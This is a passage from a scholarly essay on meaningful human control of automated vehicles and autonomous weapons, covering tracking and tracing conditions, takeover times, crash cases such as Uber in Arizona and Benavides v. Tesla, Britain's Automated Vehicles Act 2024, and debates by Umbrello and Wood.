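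Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer another reply with an example. A commander knows that an autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They hold that the weapon still satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons, even though they are the wrong reasons. By the same reasoning, the thermostat tracks Wood's wish to be comfortable.

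But this reply fits the motivating reading much better than the normative one. The law and the lives of civilians gave the commander strong normative reasons not to attack, and the weapon responded to neither. A defender who gives Wood this reply therefore concedes a point to Veluwenkamp, while one who insists on normative reasons has to say that neither the thermostat nor the unlawful weapon is under meaningful human control. This position is consistent, but it separates control from responsibility on the day of the meeting, since the forgetful host is still to blame.

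In the gun example, the shooter controls whether the gun fires but not exactly where the shots land, and Wood agrees with both statements. His objection about the wind applies only to a condition that demands a perfect response. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a sufficient one, so an ordinary breeze need not remove a soldier's control. The blind shot doesn't leave a responsibility gap either, because we can trace the harm to a person who understood what guns do and fired anyway.

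### Degrees of tracking

The appeal to a "sufficient" response brings back the problem of degrees that Michon's notion left unsolved. The problem is more pressing here because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use tracking and tracing to assess how far a system is under meaningful human control, not just whether it is. The passenger with the touch screen had three scores, one for each level. Four classes of reason and four relevant agents could produce up to 16 scores, and the account includes no method for combining them. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* finds that the concept still offers too little explicit practical guidance, though studies such as *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) have begun to combine drivers' reports with measures of their behaviour.

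The two rules might seem to help, since they rank reasons. But they are for choosing what a car should do in a conflict, and a designer who used the same ranking to compare cars would get strange results. Suppose testers check each of two cars 20 times for each class of reason:

| | Legal norms | Driver's plans | Driver's operations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.67 |
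| Car B | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.98 |

If the most distal class always takes priority, car A is under more human control than car B, because a single extra success with legal norms outweighs 20 failures elsewhere. Averaging the classes reverses this ranking but, as with Michon's levels, the result depends on weights that nobody has justified.

According to Kozlovski, there may be no correct weights to find. Sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they aren't equally good, as with a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Values such as justice also have no unit of measurement. Kozlovski concludes that the proximity scale would need an invented unit to give each reason a value. This criticism is a little too strong when applied to the two rules, which use only the order of the reasons. But ordering the reasons by distance doesn't determine what a car should do when several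 actions serve the same reason. Lucy's car could have stopped in front of the wreck instead of steering round it, and either would have served her plan to get home safely.

The account partly answers how tracking and tracing combine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make both necessary, so a high score on one can't compensate for the absence of the other. A car that responded perfectly to the law and its passengers would still not be under meaningful human control if nobody understood what it could do.

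## Who controls an automated car

Around the time the 2019 definition appeared, researchers at Delft University of Technology began applying similar ideas to real vehicles, some of them in a joint project with Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. The researchers often cite Michon but rarely use all three of his levels. In their later work, they focus more on whose reasons a car follows than on who operates it.

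### Crashes in which nobody was ready to brake

*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) presents Michon's three levels as levels of control but then considers only the lowest, the operational level, on the grounds that a failure there makes the car move wrongly and so creates danger directly. This leaves out decisions that may matter just as much, such as the driver's decision to use Autopilot on a road with junctions in the fatal Florida crash of 2016.

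That crash is one of three they analyse. In the second, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. In the third, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California two months later, and the Tesla's driver suffered minor injuries. The study relied on official reports for the first two crashes and on police statements in the media for the third.

In the Arizona crash, Uber's software detected the pedestrian 6 seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake. But Uber had disabled emergency braking and had not designed the system to alert the operator behind the wheel. She was distracted and intervened less than a second before impact. Investigators found no fault in the system, which worked as Uber had set it up.

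Calvert and colleagues conclude that none of the three drivers had operational control, because none was physically doing anything that moved the car. The software had operational control instead. In their view, analysing control in operational terms therefore reveals no gap, since either the software or the driver always has control, and the car can return control to the driver whether or not the driver is ready.

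They find the gap by applying tracking and tracing. The cars failed to brake for obstacles, so they didn't respond to an obvious human reason. The drivers probably couldn't judge their own ability to react, since research on monitoring suggests that people lose awareness of the road when they have little to do. The manufacturers knew their systems' limits but used disclaimers to shield themselves from blame. So nobody both understood the system and accepted responsibility for it.

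The conclusion seems right, but the argument needs the stronger notion of control less than they suggest. The argument depends on counting only the inputs that a driver actually makes. On the counterfactual reading, the Uber operator did have operational control in one sense, because the brake pedal worked. If we add Frankfurt's requirement that she be prepared to intervene, the gap appears at the operational level, because the software was not going to brake and the operator was not prepared to. Tracking and tracing are more useful for explaining how the designers contributed to the gap.

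Three well-publicised crashes can show that such a gap is possible, but not how often it occurs. Calvert and colleagues nevertheless extend their conclusion to SAE Levels 1 to 3 in general. This is doubtful for Level 1, where a driver using adaptive cruise control still has to steer and so has good reason to watch the road. Calvert and colleagues acknowledge that an accident need not indicate a loss of control, and that human drivers might not have prevented these crashes either.

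Some of the same researchers later studied lorries that drive in a close, automated convoy. In *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) examine control separately for each person involved and then discuss two hypothetical cases.

### Counting what a driver must be able to do

Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, tried to count the abilities that each SAE level demands of a driver. They cite Michon for the idea that meaningful control should ideally extend to strategic and tactical tasks as well as operational ones. They list his hierarchy among the classifications they could have used, but chose one by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who divided behaviour by how much thought it takes. In his scheme, people exercise skills without conscious attention, follow rules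 they have learnt, and use knowledge to reason through unfamiliar situations.

Their baseline is a European driver who has just passed the driving test. They extracted 128 skills, such as checking the oil and merging into traffic, from a list of what driving examiners assess. They took 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and 65 kinds of knowledge, such as how to handle a car that oversteers, from documents on advanced driver training. They then estimated how many of these a driver still needs as automation increases.

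| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 128 | 114–127 | 114 | 43–114 | 0–40 | 0–39 |
| Rules | 254 | 250–255 | 250 | 66–250 | 29–51 | 0–29 |
| Knowledge | 65 | 65–81 | 81 | 34–81 | 0 or unknown | 0 |

The ranges reflect differences between systems and between the conditions they can handle. Heikoop and colleagues mark most of the figures for Levels 4 and 5 as uncertain, along with the lower figure for knowledge at Level 3.

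At Level 2 automation, a driver needs 14 fewer skills than a manual driver but 16 more kinds of knowledge, because she has to understand how she and the system divide the work and when it's safe to do something else. At Level 3 she may use as few as 43 skills on an ordinary trip, but she has to take over when the system signals her to, and may then need all 128. The 85 she doesn't normally use could fade through lack of practice, so that she has to think through what she used to do automatically.

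The numbers look more exact than they are. Checking the tyres and emergency braking each count as one skill, though only braking helps when a lorry pulls out. No drivers took part, and the researchers inferred many of the figures for automated driving because they found little literature. A count based on Michon's levels might also have shown a gap in the 2019 definition. In the extreme case at Level 3, the skills that remain are mostly preparations, such as checking the oil, the tyre tread and the lights. The definition doesn't cover these because they aren't plans for a trip, manoeuvres or operations.

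Heikoop and colleagues infer that responsibility should pass to people such as designers or control-room staff as automation increases. This would help only if these people can influence what the car does.

### What designers and regulators can change

The 2024 chapter on design by Calvert and colleagues replaces Michon's levels with the scale from proximal to distal reasons, and extends that scale from people to vehicles and roads. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* still credits the three levels with making it easier to distinguish who controls a car and how.

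The chapter expresses the designer's task in a formula:

$$\text{Reasons}_{\text{ADCS}} \rightarrow \text{Reasons}_{\text{Human}} + b$$

ADCS is the automated driving control system, which should come as close as possible to people's reasons. The buffer $b$ is a safety margin, for example extra time for a handover or a request that the driver confirm a manoeuvre. Designers can use the formula as a reminder but not for calculation, because neither reasons nor the buffer has a unit.

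A car and its driver can improve in two main ways. The driver or the software may learn from experience on the road, such as a near miss that teaches a driver to leave a larger gap, or somebody outside the car may update the software or train the driver.

The chapter applies this to driver distraction, driver training and software that learns, without any new measurements. The distraction case is a good test of the 2019 definition. From the end of 2020, Tesla let people play video games on the central screen of a moving car. The company said only passengers should play, but nothing stopped the driver from playing. In late 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars, and within about a week Tesla released an update that locked the games while the car was moving. Mercedes-Benz found a similar fault in its own cars that year, reported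 it and recalled them.

On the counterfactual reading, Tesla's cars responded to the company's decision, and through the company to the regulator. But the update changed the screen display, not the driving software. It could make drivers more likely to intervene, which counts towards control only if the definition includes a condition on the driver's readiness. Calvert and colleagues add that the larger problem remains, since a driver with little to do can easily find another distraction.

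The chapter argues that designers usually give learning software narrow, measurable goals, such as a certain accuracy in recognising objects. The software can meet its goal while the car does something no person would want. For example, each component might work as specified, but nobody has checked whether the whole car brakes when it should.

### When operators feel responsible

*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis from Delft (Suryana, 2026), uses Michon's levels to classify reasons and adds a normative level for moral values above them. In interviews, experts on automated vehicles gave reasons from several of these levels at once. For example, a car that stays behind a cyclist for a long way on a narrow road is driving safely, but it may make both the cyclist and its own passengers uncomfortable. Suryana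 therefore added a supervisory layer to existing driving software. This layer scores possible paths by how well they serve the reasons of the people involved.

The thesis also uses interviews with 103 Tesla drivers, which other researchers had conducted for an earlier study. Suryana analysed 99 of them, leaving out four in German, to find out whether Tesla's partial automation is under meaningful human control in practice. The drivers had used Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of a system that also makes turns and lane changes on ordinary streets. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. Recruitment took place mostly in online groups for Tesla owners, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented.

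To assess tracking, Suryana compared drivers' accounts of four safety features with Tesla's descriptions of them and with how safe the drivers felt. Drivers were dissatisfied when a feature failed to work as Tesla intended, but they could also be dissatisfied when it worked. One driver's car stayed in its lane, as designed, but passed so close to parked vehicles that the driver felt very unsafe. In Michon's terms, the steering was correct, but the driver would have chosen a different manoeuvre.

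For tracing, Suryana counted how many drivers mentioned each of several themes:

| Theme | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Driving with both hands on the wheel | 39 |
| Driving with one hand on the wheel | 13 |
| Observing the surroundings | 17 |
| Alertness depends on whether Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta is on | 26 |
| Readiness to correct the car depends on the same thing | 28 |
| Accepting that the driver must keep control and responsibility | 19 |

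These counts include only drivers who raised a theme, so more than 19 of the 99 may have accepted responsibility. Some may also have rejected it, because Suryana dropped any theme that fewer than five drivers mentioned. The interviews do show that drivers can accept responsibility without behaving as Tesla asks. One driver described resting their hands under the wheel on motorways and jiggling it whenever a prompt appeared. Suryana treats keeping both hands on the wheel as evidence of knowledge, but this driver evidently knew the rule and had found a way round it.

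Drivers generally said they were more alert with Full Self-Driving Beta than with Autopilot, which they trusted more. Some said their attention drifted on familiar or empty motorways. Others found that automation made them more attentive because they could look further ahead and check their mirrors more often.

Suryana bases a proposition on this and a related study of trust. It states that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible during automated driving is to make sure they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. (Dutch doctoral candidates submit such propositions with their theses and have to defend them.) The interviews support a weaker claim. Drivers who sensed danger described themselves as more vigilant, but being vigilant is not the same as feeling responsible. One driver, who kept hold of the wheel mostly to avoid penalties, expected to lose in court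 if he or she blamed Autopilot for a crash. This sense of responsibility came from the law and didn't require continuous fear of the road. The interviews also didn't test other ways of keeping drivers responsible, so they can't establish that perceiving hazard is the only one.

If the proposition were true, making a car safer would make its operator feel less responsible, and designers could restore that feeling only by keeping her worried.

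Suryana also used a driving simulator to test whether recorded behaviour could replace interviews. The data captured some aspects of tracking in particular encounters, but behaviour alone was not enough to infer tracing. One would expect this if a car's response to a driver and the driver's understanding of the car are separate.

### Whether a supervisor can act in time

A supervisor's influence over the car depends on time as well as on working pedals. Suppose a car travels at speed $v$ and will reach an obstacle in $T$ seconds. If the driver takes $\tau$ seconds to start braking and then slows at a rate $a$, she can stop in time only if

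$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le vT.$$

The Uber car was travelling at about 43 mph (19.2 metres per second) when its software detected the pedestrian. With hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 26 metres to stop. Six seconds before the impact it was about 115 metres away, so an alert then would have given the operator roughly 4.6 seconds to start braking. At 1.3 seconds before the impact it was 25 metres away, and even instant braking would not quite have stopped it in time. The operator therefore had a few seconds in which she could have prevented the collision, but the system gave her no sign that she needed to brake.

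Whether 4.6 seconds is enough depends on the driver. Calvert and colleagues cite a range of 2 to 26 seconds for taking over, which comes from a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton in which nothing urgent was happening. People react faster in emergencies. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, analysed 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. An average driver could therefore have stopped the Uber car after an alert at 6 seconds, but a slow one could not have.

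Such results probably overstate how well the supervisor of a partially automated car would respond. Takeover experiments typically measure time from the moment the car asks the driver to take over. At Level 2 there may be no request, because the system may not have recognised the danger, so the driver has to notice it first, as in the Florida crash of 2016.

Training may help. Calvert and colleagues report a 2020 study by Shaw and others, in which one group of drivers received special training and another received only an operating manual. When they had to resume driving, the second group took almost ten times as long to give the road their full attention. The trained drivers also understood the car's limits better, so training could improve tracing as well as reaction times.

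A more reliable system makes its driver less ready to take over. According to figures in the same chapter, drivers in Waymo's test cars had to take over about once every 5,000 miles in 2016, while Uber's had to about once a mile in early 2017. Uber's system was inferior, but its drivers got far more practice at taking over. Some of Suryana's interviewees kept a foot near the brake only when they trusted the system less or had many cars around them. One who felt comfortable with Autopilot on the motorway rested the foot to the side.

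The 2019 definition needs a time limit to deal with these cases. We can ask whether the supervisor would notice a given hazard and brake early enough to make a difference, rather than whether the car would respond if she braked. Her operational control would then be high when she is alert and dangers develop slowly, and low when dangers appear suddenly or she is looking at her phone. She could gain and lose operational control several times on one trip.

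### Robotaxi passengers and remote assistants

A robotaxi passenger doesn't have to be ready to take over the driving. Like the passenger with the touch screen, she enters a destination and the car responds to her plan. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, also lets passengers ask the car to pull over before the end of the trip. The car then responds to a manoeuvre she wants, but its software chooses where to stop. It does not respond to her operations, because she isn't allowed to use the steering wheel even if there is one.

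The company limits even her strategic control by deciding which streets the service covers. The car will not take her to a village outside that area, even if it could physically drive there. If we count such requests as plans the car might respond to, her strategic score falls below 1, and the company has strategic control over what she can choose. If we count only destinations that the app accepts, she scores 1 however small the area is, just as the tram driver had complete control of a vehicle that could do very little.

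Someone outside the car may also influence its manoeuvres. In *Automated Vehicles*, a plain-language version of their 2024 chapter, Calvert, Johnsen and George imagine a car stuck behind double-parked vehicles. It can pass them only by crossing a solid line, which its safety settings forbid. A traffic management centre then permits it to cross the line this once, with due regard for safety.

Suppose a remote assistant at the centre decides whether the car goes or waits. She has some tactical control under the 2019 definition, although she never steers. But her range is tiny, since she has only these two options and can use them only when the car is stuck. The software determines exactly when the car moves and how far it turns.

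Waymo's account of its remote staff, published in 2024 under the name "fleet response", describes a similar division. The car can ask a remote assistant for information about a confusing situation, such as which lanes are closed, and the assistant can suggest a path. Waymo stresses that the software does not rely solely on this advice and stays in control of the vehicle at all times. The software does control the steering and the brakes, but the assistant may still have control in the sense of the 2019 definition. The car responds to her at the tactical level if it usually takes the path she suggests and would have taken a different one had she suggested that instead. It responds to her less if it often rejects her suggestions.

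The table assumes that the equipment works and that the car accepts most requests.

| Person | Plans | Manoeuvres | Operations | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of partial automation | Yes | Yes, by taking over | Yes, by taking over | Has to notice the danger in time |
| Robotaxi passenger | Yes, within the service area | A few, such as pulling over | No | Can't correct the driving |
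| Remote assistant | Not usually | Yes, when the car asks for help | No | Depends on the car to ask |

The assistant's dependence on the car matters most in an emergency. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her several metres as it tried to pull over. Suryana suggests that the crash could illustrate the risks of following traffic rules too rigidly, since the car apparently operated on the assumption that nobody would cross there. But the dragging was a different failure. The car had misclassified the collision and automatically pulled over in response, which took only seconds. An assistant who could only answer queries from the car would have had no chance to stop it.

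Robotaxis are also hard to reconcile with one reading of the tracing condition. Suryana interprets Mecacci and Santoni de Sio as requiring at least one person who remains in the vehicle's control loop and can intervene. A robotaxi on an ordinary trip would fail this requirement unless its remote staff count as being in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's original version is easier to meet, because a designer can satisfy it by understanding the car and accepting responsibility for it, even if she is not supervising the car when it crashes.

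### The user-in-charge in British law

Lawmakers have to define control more precisely, because a court has to know whom to prosecute. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts from a narrow definition, in which control of a vehicle means control of its motion. This is close to Michon and Kuiken's use of "vehicle control" for the lowest level of driving, and to the compound terms in which SAE International still permits the word "control". A passenger who sets a destination doesn't control the car in this sense.

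Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment, rather than an individual, controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings so as to intervene immediately if needed. The second condition excludes partial automation. A person supervising a Tesla is supposed to monitor it in this way, so she remains its driver in law even if the software does all the steering.

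For cars that do qualify, the Act creates the role of user-in-charge. This is a person who is in the car and in a position to control it, but isn't controlling it, while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. As a rule, she commits no offence if the car drives dangerously during that time. The company that the authorities have approved as responsible for the feature must answer for how the car drives. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as having insurance. If the car signals her to take over, her immunity ends after a set period, whether or not she has responded.

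| Person | In the Act | Under the 2019 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of partial automation | Driver | Controls the car at all three levels, if she is ready to intervene |
| User-in-charge | Able to control the car but not controlling it | Controls the destination, and also the manoeuvres and operations if she could take over in time |
| Robotaxi passenger | Not in charge; a licensed operator oversees the trip | Controls the destination |

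The largest disagreement is over the user-in-charge. On the counterfactual reading, she is like Frankfurt's coasting driver, since the car would respond to her if she took the wheel. The Act, however, distinguishes being able to take control from having it. This makes sense for criminal law. If being able to take the wheel made her a driver, she could never look away from the road without legal risk, and the self-driving feature would have little point.

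The Act comes closer to Frankfurt in its treatment of monitoring. If two people sit behind identical steering wheels in cars that respond equally well to them, and one watches the road in order to intervene while the other reads, the law treats only the first as a driver. But the Act assigns responsibility according to what a person ought to do, much as J3016 assigns roles, and not according to how ready she is to intervene. A supervisor who neglects her duty doesn't become a user-in-charge, because her car has no authorised self-driving feature. A user-in-charge who sleeps through a demand to take over can be liable for driving that she has no practical way to influence.

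Unlike the 2019 definition, the Act also addresses how a product's name or advertising influences what drivers expect. It allows the government to restrict certain terms to authorised vehicles and makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. Much of the Act depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

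### Benavides v. Tesla

American courts have had to apply older law to crashes. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

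McGee's foot was on the accelerator. In that model of car, pressing the pedal overrode the cruise control's set speed and kept the cruise control from braking, while the automatic steering stayed on. At the operational level, the speed therefore responded to McGee's foot, and the steering responded to the software unless he turned the wheel. In the Florida crash of 2016, by contrast, the driver's last input came almost two minutes before the impact.

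On either reading, the definition gives McGee operational control over the car's speed, because he was pressing a pedal and the car was responding. But he testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for anything in front of it. The car's response to the pedal defeated his plan to arrive without hitting anybody. He also wasn't prepared to intervene, so on Frankfurt's stricter account he wasn't guiding the car, even though his foot was making it go faster.

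Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was speeding and had overridden Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had failed to warn them adequately. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

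Under both the verdict and the definition, more than one party can affect what a car does. By the counterfactual test, Tesla had some control over this trip, because the car would not have steered itself through Key Largo if the company had restricted Autopilot to motorways. McGee had control too, and the jury gave him the larger share of the fault.

But the jury's percentages don't measure control. Shares of fault have to add up to 100%, whereas two agents can both have full control of the same car. The jury also judged whether Tesla's design and warnings were adequate, which requires a standard for what a manufacturer ought to do. The definition of control includes no such standard. Under it, Tesla would have had the same control over the car if the company had chosen its restrictions carefully and the crash had happened anyway, though a jury might then have found Tesla blameless. The punitive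 damages, which make up most of what Tesla was ordered to pay, are meant to punish and deter misconduct, so they need not be proportional to anybody's share of fault or control.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, but Tesla could still appeal.

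## Who controls an autonomous weapon

Armed forces use the same three words as Michon, but in a different order. In military doctrine, the strategic level covers a country's aims in a war, the operational level covers the campaigns that serve those aims, and the tactical level covers single battles and engagements. An officer working at the operational level may be planning a month of air strikes, whereas Michon's operational level covers actions such as pressing a pedal while driving.

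The table matches the main tasks in an air strike to both schemes.

| Task | Michon's level | Level in military doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Mission plan: what to attack, where, when and with which weapon | Strategic | Operational or tactical, depending on the size of the mission |
| Choosing a target on the spot and approaching it | Tactical | Tactical |
| Steering the aircraft and releasing the weapon | Operational | Tactical |

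Michon's distinction between plans, manoeuvres and operations fits the use of weapons only roughly. Planners sometimes choose the exact target in advance, which makes that choice part of the plan. Releasing a bomb also differs from pressing an accelerator because it cannot be reversed a moment later.

Umbrello's *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (2021) cites the 2019 paper by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, as does Wood, but neither mentions Michon or the definition of control drawn from his model. Applying that definition to their examples therefore goes beyond what they claim.

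### Control over individual attacks

The demand for meaningful human control dates from 2013, when Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, called on the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons. According to Wood, Moyes coined the phrase in that appeal and wanted efforts at a ban to centre on a robust definition of such control "over individual attacks". Article 36 said little at first about what would make control meaningful. Human Rights Watch took up the demand and wrote in 2016 that people should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

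Under Michon's notion of control, a commander can control an autonomous weapon without knowing which targets it will hit. Suppose she orders it to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map within the next hour. If she had named another square, the weapon would have gone there, so it responds to her plan and is under her control by the 2019 definition. But she doesn't know which vehicles it will hit. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) quotes a description that treats this as the central feature of autonomous weapons: the user sets a general target profile, but neither chooses nor knows the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

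In symbols, let $x$ be her plan and let the weapon carry out the attacks

$$A(x) = \{a_1, a_2, \dots, a_k\}.$$

The definition requires only that this set fit $x$ and change when $x$ changes. Control over individual attacks requires that each attack $a_i$ happen only if somebody approves it in a separate decision $d_i$. If the weapon finds twelve vehicles, the commander has still made only one decision, so she can't spare the ninth vehicle if its crew climbs out to surrender. The loose-reins objection applies here too, with lives at stake rather than a passenger's comfort.

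Wood thinks the stricter requirement is untenable and calls it a "ban in disguise". In international law an "attack" can be a large combined effort, so control over an attack need not mean control over each strike. If each strike counts as an attack, the requirement excludes many weapons that armed forces have used for decades. Missile defences and the active protection systems on tanks, which shoot down incoming projectiles, often work without a person in the loop. The requirement might also exclude a shell that splits into several warheads, since whoever fires it can't foresee exactly what each will encounter.

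Human Rights Watch would hardly object to the word "ban", because it wrote in the same 2016 report that only a ban could guarantee meaningful control. The fact that existing weapons fail a standard isn't a decisive objection to it either. Missile defence is a better argument, because few people would want a ship's crew to approve each shot at an incoming missile. That shows that control over individual strikes can't be necessary for every weapon, but not that a plan is enough when the targets are people.

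### Ekelhof's air strike

Critics of autonomous weapons often compare them with weapons that a person fires. In a 2019 paper, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof examined how much that person decides. Her example, which Umbrello retells step by step, is a conventional air strike on a military compound at night, under heavy cloud and rain.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a briefing package with a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, the recommended number and type of weapons, the desired points of impact and a weather forecast. In this case the planners expect little harm to civilians if the crew takes certain precautions. The mission then has six steps.

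| Step | What the pilot does | What others have done or will do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound | Stored the coordinates in the aircraft and the bomb |
| Fix | Relies on onboard systems to identify the target, without looking at it | Confirmed the target during planning |
| Track | Stays within range; the compound doesn't move | Nothing more |
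| Target | Enters data into the aircraft and the weapon system | Checked that the strike is lawful and estimated the harm to civilians |
| Engage | Authorises the release at the moment the computer suggests | Chosen a bomb that steers itself by GPS |
| Assess | Sees little through the cloud | Ground forces may have to inspect the damage |

Under the 2019 definition, the pilot has operational control in Michon's sense, because the aircraft follows his inputs and the bomb falls only if he releases it. He also meets Frankfurt's requirement, since he is awake and could turn back at any moment. But he has almost nothing to base that decision on, because he sees only cloud however carefully he looks. The Uber operator in Arizona, by contrast, could have seen the pedestrian by looking up.

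Umbrello concludes that the pilot's control isn't sufficiently meaningful, because the pilot lacks what Article 36 once called "cognitive clarity and awareness" of the situation. He argues that the control that matters lies with the military as an organisation, whose planners, lawyers and weapons specialists settled nearly everything before the pilot took off. He thinks participants in the international debate focus too much on one operator and one weapon, and too little on this division of labour. He even thinks that replacing the human in such a strike with a machine "appears benign".

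The example supports him less than it seems to, because a pilot attacking a fixed target in bad weather has about as little to do as possible. On a clear day he might see a line of buses at the gate and turn back, and even at night headquarters could call him off by radio. Umbrello notes that briefings are less detailed when the target moves, so the crew has to decide more in the air. The strike shows that a person can release a weapon without having much control over the result, but a single case can't establish how much control pilots usually have.

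The definition also has a gap. The pilot appears to be in charge if we look only at who releases the bomb, but a whole staff is in charge if we consider the plan, and perhaps no one on that staff knows everything in the briefing package.

### Umbrello's two tiers

Umbrello responds by joining two accounts of control that others had developed separately. He calls the first tier the operational level, by which he means military planning as Ekelhof describes it. He also says that the pilot has "direct operational control" when flying the aircraft and releasing the bomb, which is closer to Michon's usage. At the second tier, the design level, he adopts the tracking and tracing conditions of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven.

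Each tier depends on the other. Planners can restrict where and when a weapon is used, but they can't choose it responsibly unless they know how it will behave there. To make a weapon responsive to its users' reasons, designers first have to learn those reasons, including the rules of engagement. Umbrello therefore wants planners on the design teams. He expects weapons that meet strict conditions at both tiers to be under meaningful human control even when they select and attack targets on their own.

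Umbrello's test case is an autonomous weapon that kills civilians. It can kill them only within the area that the planners set. If the deaths stay within the harm that the planners estimated and accepted as proportionate, investigators can trace them to the briefing. If the weapon kills far more people than that, it has behaved in a way its users did not intend, and investigators have to ask whether its designers made it responsive enough to its users' intentions. If they did not, he regards its deployment as unlawful.

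The two tiers give investigators a good list of people to question, but they don't ensure that any of those people can answer. The tracing condition still fails if only the designers understand the weapon and only the commanders accept responsibility for it. Putting planners on the design team would make this less likely, though those planners may have moved to other posts by the time anyone uses the weapon.

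Umbrello also acknowledges that a ground robot may meet changing situations its planners never considered, even inside the permitted area, so planning alone may not provide enough control. Better design might help. He therefore suggests that any ban should distinguish between types of weapon, such as aerial and ground-based ones, rather than prohibit autonomy as such.

### Wood's anti-tank weapon

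Wood goes further and defends weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch, which he calls "off-the-loop" systems. A person is "in the loop" if she takes part directly in the system's decisions, and "on the loop" if the system works by itself but she can override it at any time.

He argues that people can exercise control before launch, by limiting what the weapon could possibly do:

- **Hardware.** A weapon with a single grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away.
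- **Place and time.** The user can keep it away from civilians, or program it to switch itself off after an hour.
- **Target profile.** The user can set which sensor readings count as a target, how certain the identification must be, and which markings the weapon must never attack.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can reliably tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A user who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still deployed. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He holds that people need to be in the policy loop but not in the firing loop.

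More sensors can also help, according to Wood, especially if the weapon has to get a match from each before it fires. Some invented numbers show when this works. Suppose each of three sensors takes a bulldozer for a tank one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong together only

$$0.2^3 = 0.008$$

of the time, or less than 1%. But a bulldozer is heavy, loud and made of metal, so the features that fool one sensor are likely to fool the others. If the same bulldozers fool all three, the rate stays at 20%. A camera would help more than a fourth sensor of the same kind, because it responds to a different feature, the vehicle's appearance. The requirement has a cost too. If each sensor recognises a real tank 90% of the time, again independently, all three agree on only about 73% of tanks. Wood accordingly lets users switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where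 a tank may leave little trace.

Under the 2019 definition, the user of this weapon has a high strategic score. She also has some tactical control, since the target profile gives the weapon instructions for manoeuvres in advance. But the weapon responds only to her plan at launch, and changing that plan afterwards has no effect on its behaviour. Her position is much like that of the child who aims her sledge and lets go, except that the weapon can correct its course.

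So a great deal depends on how much can change while the weapon is out of reach. If it searches an empty training ground for ten minutes, $x_0$ will probably still be what the user wants at the end. If it searches a town for six hours, she may well have changed her mind. Wood replies that circumstances can change even between firing a bullet and hitting the target, which is true, but a bullet is usually in the air for a second or two. His argument relies mainly on his limits on time and place, and it is much harder to make for a weapon with a long range and a large fuel tank.

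Wood also requires competence, which the definition does not. In his view, users control a weapon only if they know it well enough to reasonably foresee and limit its results. He assumes that users act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. This makes his view stricter than Michon's notion and closer to the tracing condition than his criticism of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggests. He writes that people who use unpredictable weapons still control them, and he treats any lack of predictability as a possible breach of the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. But a user who can't foresee what a weapon will do doesn't seem to meet his competence requirement.

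### Decision aids

Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which she hands it over. In his example of the first kind, an anti-tank weapon, she decides in advance what to destroy and the machine carries this out. His example of the second is an AI decision aid that searches through intelligence data and recommends targets. A person can therefore have less control over a weapon that waits for her to approve every target than over the anti-tank weapon.

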